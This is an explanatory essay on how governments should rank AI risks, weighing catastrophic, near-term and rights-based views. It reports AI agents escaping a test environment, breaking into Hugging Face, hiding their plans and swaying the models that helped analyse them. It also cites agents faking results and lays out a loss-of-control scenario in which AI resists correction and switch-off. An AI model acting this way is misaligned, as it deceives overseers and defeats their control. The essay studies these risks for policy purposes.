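# Which AI risks should governments put first? Catastrophic, near-term and rights-based answers compared

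## What it means for a government to put one AI risk before another

Artificial intelligence (AI) has already harmed identifiable people. Software has fired workers, and police have jailed innocent people on mistaken facial recognition matches. Other possible harms are far larger but have not happened, such as an AI-designed pathogen that kills millions, or an AI system that its makers can no longer shut down. Governments have to decide which of these to work on first. Since 2023, officials, researchers, companies and campaign groups have publicly argued about that choice, partly because they disagree about how likely the larger harms are and what a government owes to whom.

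### What governments run short of

Legislative time is the most visible shortage. In mid-September 2026, the US House of Representatives had one week left before a break that would last until after the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Members had introduced one bill to let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", and another to require developers to keep a working off switch. Others had announced proposals for a ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and for guidelines on tracking AI agents, programs that carry out tasks without constant human supervision. Unless the House gives AI more time overall, committee hours used on these proposals leave fewer for bills on hiring software or deepfakes.

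Regulators' staff are just as scarce. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act against the makers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. In July 2026 the office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official said in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. The Commission is adding 38 people, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The research group Pour Demain thinks supervising general-purpose models alone will require at least 160 people by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

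Advice on how to use these few people already conflicts. The AI researcher Théophile Touzet told Tech Policy Press that the office should concentrate on the handful of companies with the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, urged the Commission not to put all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control, according to the Swedish Dagens PS article *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

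Governments also enforce rules in some order, whether or not they announce one. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one about the safety and security of models and the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. But the Commission had also proposed to delay the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Lawfare notes that the proposal left the powers over general-purpose models unchanged. The Commission's stated reason was that technical standards might not be ready, but the effect would be to police model makers well before employers.

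Diplomatic goodwill and research money are limited too. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Finland, Norway and 20 other countries want an international body to monitor AI safety, and the European Commission backs them despite American resistance. A government that presses Washington on this probably has less goodwill left for other requests. Research money is easier to split, because a ministry can fund work on a distant risk while its regulators deal with present ones.

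A list of risks does very little to settle which ones a government should put first. The Commission's list of systemic risks, as quoted by AP, runs from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents through loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation to threats to fundamental rights. Touzet and Lazaro Cabrera could both accept that list and still disagree about which company an inspector should visit. A list also doesn't show which aim to favour when two conflict. A company that releases a model for anyone to download helps outside researchers and makes the technology more transparent, but it cannot take the model back if dangerous abilities are discovered. A government most worried about misuse will want to restrict such releases, while one most worried about the power of a few large companies will want to protect them.

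### Three approaches, and a fourth view

The catastrophist approach is the view that governments should first prevent AI harms that are very large or irreversible, even if their probability is uncertain. Its supporters reason that extinction would be permanent, whereas a state can usually correct a bad benefits algorithm after it causes harm.

The near-term harm approach is the view that governments should first deal with documented harms from AI systems already in use. The victims are known, and regulators can check whether a remedy works. Some supporters add that a state that learns to control current systems will be better at controlling future ones.

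The fundamental-rights approach starts from legal rights and the duties they create, which cannot be overridden just because the total benefit would exceed the total harm. It often prioritizes the same cases as the near-term harm approach, but for a different reason. If a wrongful arrest breaches a right, the state has a duty to prevent and remedy it whether it happens to ten people or ten thousand, and that duty also covers systems not yet deployed.

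Against all of these stands the view that no AI risk justifies slowing development, because speed and competition with rival countries matter more.

### The words for the risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 essay *Existential Risks* defines an existential risk as one that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. The limit must be permanent, so Bostrom classed a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years, as "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover. The essay adds that such events could still be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted groups.

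A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm from which recovery may be possible. Laws and studies set different thresholds for the number of deaths or amount of damage that counts as catastrophic, so the term means little unless the threshold is stated.

In this debate, near-term harm means documented harm from systems already in use. Systemic risk is a legal term from the EU AI Act. Under Article 3(65), as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale through the products built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of actual or foreseeable damage to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A threat to rights can therefore be a systemic risk without being catastrophic.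 The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are also called frontier models.

Writers on every side blur these terms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues give examples in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on one side of this dispute, but the examples come from both sides. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who takes extinction seriously, used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors used "catastrophic" and "existential" in an overview of catastrophic AI risks without saying how they differ. Among the critics, Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, switched between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". Joy Buolamwini, known for research on bias in facial recognition, moved from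 lethal weapons to individual deaths to structural violence without separating them. Swoboda and colleagues propose to keep "existential" for extinction alone. That is narrower than Bostrom's definition and leaves out, for instance, a dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

Politicians have used "existential" even more broadly. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a speech given in London on 1 November 2023, US vice president Kamala Harris (2023) first applied the word to AI-made bioweapons that could endanger millions of lives. On the definitions above, that risk is catastrophic and only possibly existential. She then asked whether losing a health plan because of a faulty algorithm was not existential for a pensioner. The question has moral force and resembles Bostrom's remark about events that are terminal for some people, but a word that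 covers both cases does not help anyone choose between them. Harris concluded that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk" and did not rank the risks.

### Why "near-term against long-term" misleads

The quarrel is poorly described as one between present and future harms, though journalists and campaigners often describe it that way. A researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in 2026 wrote that AI could "kill us all in a decade", as WLRN reported, and a decade is shorter than the life of most laws. Critics also don't usually object that extinction is too far off. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, called the claim that AI might destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Her objection is to the evidence, and it would apply whatever the predicted date.

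Each camp also has both documented and uncertain concerns. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, and days later Anthropic said that its models had broken into three organisations during testing, according to AP. Neither event was a catastrophe, but both were the kind of failure that catastrophists had warned about. On the other side, fake videos exist, but the forecast that they will undermine democracy is contested.

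People disagree mainly about how much evidence a government needs before it acts, and whether it needs less when the possible harm is very large. An interviewee of Tech Policy Press accepted that the AI Office could start with cyber risks, but warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control merely because no "warning shot" had occurred. Someone who wants documented harm first would answer that regulators without evidence cannot tell a real danger from an imagined one. Timing still matters somewhat, since a government that is confident a danger is decades away has time to wait and learn.

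### Official priorities before 2023, and the two open letters

That confidence shaped early policy. Official documents from 2016 to 2021 dealt mainly with bias, privacy and the safety of existing systems. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, goes further and says that American and European documents of those years never listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. This is not quite right. The Obama administration's 2016 report on AI described a scenario in which humans end up "extinct at worst", in a passage that appears in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the dangers of AI more capable than humans.)

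The White House committee behind that report knew of the fear but judged that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not the fear was justified. In its view, government should deal with security, privacy and safety problems already in view and fund research on the rest. The committee also agreed with private experts that AI able to match a person at every cognitive task was at least decades away. Much of the argument depends on that forecast, so a government that expects such systems within a few years cannot simply adopt the conclusion.

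The open quarrel began in March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a Future of Life Institute letter dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety rules for independent auditors to check. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Bengio, Elon Musk and the economist Daron Acemoglu. It warned of risks ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "loss of control of our civilization", and proposed measures including watermarks for synthetic media and legal liability for harm.

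The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Timnit Gebru and her co-authors replied on 31 March through her research institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the proposals, such as watermarking, and that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. But they objected to the letter's emphasis, saying it dwelt on hypothetical "powerful digital minds" and did nothing about the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media or the concentration of power. They asked for laws to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products put out. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, told Reuters that the letter "asserts a set of priorities" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

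A second text followed on 30 May, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Bengio, his fellow Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Read literally, the sentence compares extinction from AI with dangers outside AI and does not rank it above biased algorithms. The organisers' *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) also called it "crucial" to address harms people already felt. Critics nevertheless interpreted the statement as a ranking, and many argued that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms (the distraction claim).

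### The Bletchley summit

The British government invited governments, companies and researchers to an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and decided beforehand to focus on two risks from frontier models: misuse, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control. Its *AI Safety Summit introduction* explained that these risks needed urgent international discussion, while the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process were already working on other harms. It added that the government did not mean to minimise wider risks to society.

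More than 100 trade unions, rights groups and experts were unconvinced, and told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in an open letter that for millions of people the harms of AI were "felt in the here and now". The letter, which Cantwell-Corn (2023) summarised on 30 October in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, named unfair loan decisions, biometric surveillance and discredited predictive policing, a mixture of near-term and rights-based complaints. The signatories objected as much to the guest list, which they said included large companies but too few of the people whom AI affects most.

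Three of the four roundtables about risks on the first day concerned extreme ones: misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control. The participants' conclusions were more cautious than that agenda suggests. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the misuse group thought that models like GPT-4 made attacks only "slightly easier" for less sophisticated attackers, though it expected the danger to grow. The group on loss of control agreed that existing models posed no existential risk, but it found too little evidence to rule one out for future models and thought that a pause in some frontier development might be suitable. The fourth group, on AI in society, described "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

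The chair's closing statement did rank the risks, though only mildly. The UK government wrote that participants had recognised misuse, loss of control and capability leaps as "particularly pressing", whereas the danger to democracy and rights appeared among "suggestions". This shows what Britain put first at one meeting, but not that British regulators neglected bias or privacy, which had other forums. The unions and rights groups still had a point, because few of those forums could bring so many ministers and company heads together.

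The dispute intensified again in September 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, WLRN reported. Two days later President Donald Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

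## The case for putting catastrophic risks first

The company heads who backed a slowdown in September 2026 were drawing on an argument that philosophers and computer scientists had developed over more than two decades. It has four premises:

1. Advanced AI could cause harm on a vast scale, up to the death of everyone.
2. Some of this harm would be permanent, so governments could not learn from a first failure.
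3. The companies that build AI would not bear the full cost of a disaster, so they take more risk than the public would choose.
4. Preparation takes years, and the warning may be shorter than that.

Catastrophists conclude that governments should put these risks first and start before anyone can prove that a disaster is coming. This conclusion also depends on how likely a disaster is, because even an enormous harm should not come first if it has practically no chance of happening. Expert estimates differ widely, and many catastrophists claim only that the chance is too high to ignore.

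### Size, permanence, cost and time

A catastrophe can be much smaller than extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people. This counts everyone affected, not only the dead, so the chapter's examples include mass unemployment as well as pandemics. Someone who finds talk of extinction absurd could still accept that AI might do harm on this scale.

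The claim about permanence applies only to existential risks. Governments manage many technologies by learning from failures. When an aircraft crashes, for example, investigators look for the fault and regulators make airlines fix it in the rest of the fleet. Grey and Segerie point out that this approach cannot work for existential risks, which leave no chance to recover. The survivors of a lesser catastrophe could learn from it, so a government that believes only in catastrophic risk has a weaker reason to act ahead of the evidence, though few people would choose to wait for a disaster that kills a hundred million people.

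A company that releases a stronger model sooner keeps the extra revenue, but the whole public shares the loss if the model causes a disaster. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and a common remedy is to make the company pay for it. Lawsuits cannot make a company pay in full for the largest harms, because the damages could exceed what it owns and nobody could sue after human extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls liability vital in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but says that it "cannot do the job on its own".

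Competition adds to the problem. Joe Benton, who had left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race where, if they stop, less conscientious people take their place, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Countries can be trapped in the same way. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes how researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modelled a race between two rivals mathematically. The more the rivals expect to gain from winning, the fewer the conditions under which both would rationally agree to pause. President Trump has said "Whoever wins AI, wins", which corresponds to the maximum prize in that model.

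Preparing to regulate AI can take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before its powers over model makers began. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Even someone who doubts that disaster is near could accept that governments move more slowly than AI, and use this to justify hiring inspectors and passing reporting rules early. The argument gives less support to an immediate ban.

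### Misuse and loss of control

Catastrophists describe two main ways in which AI could cause such harm, and each depends on different assumptions.

In the misuse pathway, people use AI to build weapons or attack computer systems. This assumes that someone wants to do harm on a large scale, that AI gives them an ability they would otherwise lack, and that safeguards fail. It does not assume that AI has its own goals or is smarter than people. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system built to design medicines and used it to generate designs for thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. An attacker would still have to make and deliver the substance.

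In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons, the Associated Press reported. This is evidence that people try to misuse AI, and it suggests that safeguards sometimes work. Misuse seems more likely to cause a catastrophe than human extinction, because extinction would require an attacker to reach every human community on Earth.

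The loss-of-control pathway needs more assumptions. Swoboda and colleagues set it out roughly as follows:

- People cannot specify exactly what they want. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then could not eat.
- Whatever goal an AI system has, some things will help it to reach that goal, such as staying switched on, gaining resources and keeping the goal unchanged. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.
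- A system that can improve itself may become far more intelligent than people in a short time.
- When people notice that it is doing the wrong thing and try to correct it, it resists.
- Because it plans and persuades better than they do, they cannot regain control.

This pathway dominates writing on existential risk because its outcome could be permanent. But each step could fail, and a government that accepts the first two need not accept the rest. Even Anthropic, which is trying to build such systems, is tentative about self-improvement. Its *When AI builds itself* says that AI able to build its own successors "might increase the risks of humans losing control".

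The two pathways also call for different rules. A government can guard against misuse by restricting who uses a model and what it will help them do. Loss of control could begin inside a company before it releases a model, so rules that apply only on release would come too late.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Something of this kind happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their safeguards reduced. AI agents running on those models escaped from the closed test environment, coordinated without human direction and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. According to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), the attack took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI said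 the incident had not affected its customers' data. The agents were apparently trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Some details are more worrying than the damage. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents had been breaking into systems undetected for two months before they reached Hugging Face, and had tried to keep their plans secret. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, including some from METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI could cause catastrophes. But OpenAI let them examine only the week of the Hugging Face attack and gave them only a few days in its offices. METR found that the agents' reasoning often persuaded the AI models it was using to help with the analysis.

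For catastrophists, the incident was a real example of something that had been part of a thought experiment, and it was not the only one. In May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, The Decoder reported. Some agents escaped from test environments, some faked results and some tried to hide what they had done. This is good evidence that current systems sometimes pursue a goal in ways their makers never wanted, and hide it.

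The incident is weaker evidence for the later steps of the loss-of-control pathway. Nobody was hurt, and the test conditions explain part of what the agents did, because OpenAI had set them to hack and had weakened their safeguards. The agents also sacrificed some of their own to help the group succeed. That fits the idea that a machine would value survival only as a means to its goal, but it does not show a machine trying to avoid being switched off.

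A law that applies to a model only after its release would have missed this incident, because the main cause was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, told The Indian Express that reporting such incidents is still voluntary and that Congress should make it mandatory.

### Amodei's call for slower development

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was the break-in, and the second was that AI had begun to help build its own successors and progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

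Amodei did not ask companies to stop training models. He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and promised them desks, badges and laptops.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. In the United States this may need a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
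- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

He said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He argued that one or two extra years of research on current models could greatly reduce the danger. His proposal is easier to judge than a general call for caution because one can ask whether companies use the time for safety work.

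More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automated development of AI, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development, and measures to pace progress generally. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

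The New Indian Express argued that nobody could verify the plan's speed limit. Satellites could count the missiles limited by Cold War treaties, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering everyday questions. Placing evaluators inside companies would partly solve this in countries that let them in, but the plan has no equally good answer for a rival that refuses.

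Mowshowitz, who is more worried than Amodei, complained that Amodei asserts that companies can build AI safely but barely argues for it. In his essay, he also doubted the safeguards. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the law without revealing much, and evaluators had not received all the access that companies promised. His criticism seems fair on the existing evidence. Amodei gives good reasons to think that careful companies reduce the risk, but not that they reduce it enough.

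### Future generations or people alive today

Both of Amodei's reasons for slowing down concern dangers to people alive today, as does the former Anthropic researcher's resignation warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade. Other catastrophists' arguments depend much more on people who do not yet exist. They count all the generations that would otherwise have lived as part of the loss in Bostrom's definition.

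The difference matters when a government compares a catastrophe with human extinction. Suppose one pandemic kills nine people in ten and another kills everyone. The second is about a ninth worse if only living people count, but vastly worse if future generations count too. Someone who counts future generations may therefore want to put extinction first even if its probability is tiny, though this depends on a disputed view about what we owe to people who may never be born.

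The version of the argument about living people avoids this dispute but needs a higher probability of catastrophe, though not a very high one. A 1% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

Supporters of the two versions should also disagree about delay. Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, some people who are now ill will die because of a slowdown. Someone who counts all future generations could accept a delay of decades, because those deaths are few by comparison. Someone who counts only the living has to weigh those patients against everyone a disaster might kill, and will probably find a short slowdown with a definite purpose easier to defend than an indefinite ban.

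### The objection that the danger is speculative

Critics such as Melanie Mitchell think governments should not organise their work around events that nobody has seen. Catastrophists answer that no one can document an extinction in advance, so requiring documented harm would prevent governments from acting on the worst risks. This is true, but the same argument could be made for any imagined apocalypse.

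A better reply is to ask for evidence about the steps that would lead to disaster. By that standard the case is stronger than it was in 2023, because researchers have now recorded deception, escapes and unauthorised attacks. The step from a break-in without casualties to a disaster that people cannot stop remains speculative. Amodei's forecast about the internet is at least specific enough to check by September 2027.

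Some people who put catastrophic risks first accept part of the criticism. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that some of the loudest voices of 2023 and 2024 had called for extreme actions "without having the evidence that would justify them", and had made a backlash inevitable.

### The Argument from Human Frailty

Other critics accept that AI could be very dangerous but blame people for the danger. Swoboda and colleagues assembled the Argument from Human Frailty from remarks in the press, and no single critic necessarily holds all of it. Its premise is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only when combined with human failings, such as ignorance, recklessness, malice or belief in hype. If so, governments can reduce the threat by reducing those failings. They have good reasons to do that anyway, so they have little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligent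 machine takes over.

The last step is the weak one. Governments can work on human failings and takeover scenarios at once, and they may need to study the scenarios to learn which failings matter most. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that danger always requires a human failing, since several research groups could each act sensibly and still create a danger together. A defender could call their lack of coordination a failing too, but then every technological accident would count as one, and the argument would no longer help a government decide what to do.

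They add that humanity may get only one chance to deal with a hostile superintelligence, and that people may be too limited to manage it. Hinton and Yann LeCun, two leading AI researchers, disagree so sharply about the danger that at least one must be badly wrong.

Still, the argument fits the Hugging Face incident quite well. People reduced the safeguards and then failed to notice the agents for two months. Better isolation and monitoring might have prevented it, whatever one believes about superintelligence. A government could reasonably require such precautions first, provided it also pays someone to find out when they would no longer be enough.

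### The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument

The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument holds that even if a dangerous superintelligence is possible, humanity would have several opportunities to prevent a disaster. People could decide not to build the system, keep control of the electricity and chips it needs, avoid a fully automated economy, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the answer to a "Doomsday Computer" was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that humans would notice the danger and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI poses an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.

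Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints after a superintelligence exists would probably fail. It could earn money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and store copies of itself in many places. Much of this follows from their definition of superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds people in virtually every field. A less capable system might need human workers to run its power stations for years, and the checkpoints could work during that time.

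They think deciding not to build such a system is more promising, but this requires people to recognise the danger in time and to cooperate. No leading laboratory paused after the open letter of March 2023. The mood had changed by September 2026, when the heads of several rival companies endorsed Amodei's essay within 48 hours, although endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out.

Schmidt's confidence that people would notice also looks too strong, given how late OpenAI discovered the break-in. Acting on this argument would require more of governments than its supporters usually suggest, because a checkpoint works only if someone watches it and has the power to stop what is happening.

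### Dangerous tools and machine motives

Other critics accept the misuse pathway but reject the one that depends on a machine's motives, because they consider those motives irrelevant. They argue that a program that can break into a hospital's computers is a threat in any criminal's hands, so governments should control such programs and stop worrying about their motives.

This approach usefully directs regulators to abilities they can test. It also fits OpenAI's response to the break-in, which was to promise stricter network limits, more isolated tests and better monitoring. But no criminal was involved in the break-in. Keeping a tool away from bad people does not help if the tool attacks a third party while its owner is using it for something else.

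Investigators can look for a "motive" without assuming that a machine has an inner life. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to find out how training and deployment produced the agents' behaviour. The answer would matter most outside the laboratory, because a company can isolate agents during a test, but customers have to give them access to email, files and the internet for real work.

### The fear of emergency powers

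Measures to prevent catastrophe can be dangerous too. The bill to let the US commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development would give one official great power on the basis of a forecast. A government could use that power against a company whose owner had criticised the president, or to help a favoured competitor. Outsiders would struggle to challenge the decision if the evidence was secret. If the forecast was wrong, the public would have lost some of its freedom without becoming any safer.

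People who put catastrophic risks first also have reason to worry about entrenched power, because a regime that nobody could ever remove would itself be an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and reports that he named AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments. A state that does nothing may therefore leave great power with a few executives, but if it takes emergency control, it may keep that power for itself.

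Lawmakers can reduce the risk of abuse by narrowly defining when the government may order a suspension, giving courts a prompt review, and making each order expire unless the legislature renews it. These limits would slow the government a little, which matters if agents can do their damage in days. Incident reporting and outside evaluators carry much less risk of abuse, and they would produce the evidence a court would need to uphold a suspension.

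## The case for putting documented present harms first

A court reviewing an emergency order against an AI company would have to judge a forecast. When AI has already hurt someone, the court can look at what happened. Supporters of the near-term harm approach think governments should start with such cases, for four reasons:

- Nobody has to estimate whether the harm will occur, because it is already occurring.
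- Regulators can try a remedy, measure whether it works and improve it.
- A particular company or agency is responsible, and a court can order it to stop or pay.
- Many victims never chose to use the AI system and could do little to avoid it.

A government can accept some of these reasons without the others, and recent cases support some better than others.

### Fake nudes, a wrongful arrest and a teenager's death

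In late 2025 the social network X let users edit pictures with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and large numbers of users then asked the chatbot to undress women and children in pictures. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, according to Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. The New York Times journalists estimated that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated just over three million sexualised images of men, women or children, but it counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. It estimated that 23,000 of the images were of children, based on 101 it found in a sample of 20,000.

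In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams after facial recognition software matched him to video of a man who had exposed himself to a woman in Manhattan. The woman had described a man about eight inches shorter than Williams, but she then picked Williams's photograph from a line-up. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors eventually dropped the case, The New York Times reported.

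Harm from chatbots is harder to trace. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google. A federal judge let most of the case go ahead in May 2025, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused the death. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that would be 1.2 million people a week, but the figure does not show how many of them the chatbot harmed or helped.

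### Certainty, and remedies that regulators can test

People suffered in all three cases, whereas no AI-made pandemic has yet been documented. The extent and cause of the harm can still be uncertain. Documentation is also uneven. Databases of AI incidents rely on news reports, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). Putting documented harms first will therefore favour harms that make the news over less visible ones, such as the harm to job applicants who never learn that software rejected them.

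The claim about remedies has better support. Detroit police, who had wrongly arrested another man, agreed in 2024 not to arrest anyone on a facial recognition match alone, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. The same rule in New York would probably have kept Williams out of jail.

People outside X could also check whether its fixes worked. On 8 January the company limited Grok's image generation to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images. It later stopped the chatbot's public account from putting real people in bikinis. But Conger and colleagues found that Grok's own app and website still let users make sexual images in private. A courtroom demonstration on 9 March showed that Grok could still undress people in images without their consent, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images* (2026).

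An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Mantzarlis (2026) and Benjamin Shultz reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited "nudifier" sites were still open in Germany and Italy that morning. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. They uploaded an AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it because of its content, and six returned a nude image for free.

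The test could not prove that the sites broke the law, because the person in the picture did not exist and so nobody's consent was missing. Mantzarlis suggests letting investigators test with real photographs that people donate for the purpose. It is also unfair to judge a ban on its first day, especially when some regulators were not yet in place. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the ones they needed. But anyone can repeat the test in six months to see whether the ban is working. There is no equivalent test for a law against human extinction, although regulators can test parts of one, such as whether a model's safeguards stop it from helping to make a weapon.

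### Someone to hold responsible

xAI told a Dutch court that it could not stop all abuse of its tools and should not pay for what malicious users did. The Amsterdam District Court was not persuaded. On 26 March 2026 it ordered X and xAI to stop generating such images in the Netherlands or each pay €100,000 a day, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*. No European court had previously issued a binding order of this kind against an AI image generator. Offlimits (2026), the Dutch centre on online abuse that brought the case, says the total penalty cannot exceed €10 million. It also says Grok must stop undressing people everywhere, because the chatbot does not check where they live.

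Offlimits sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened an investigation of X in January and had yet to decide in October whether X had broken the law, according to its *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*. The EU's Digital Services Act already required very large platforms to assess the risks they create, but Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. She asks whether Europe needs the new ban as much as it needs to enforce the old law. Her question is fair because a government can put present harms first on paper and still leave its regulators unable to act quickly.

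Responsibility is also harder to assign when the culprit is not a well-known company. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that most fake pornography is on small and often offshore sites that the EU's strictest platform rules do not cover. It proposes that app stores, payment providers and web hosts share responsibility. The European Commission took a small step in that direction on the first day of the ban, when it asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudifier apps off their services.

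### People who could not avoid the harm

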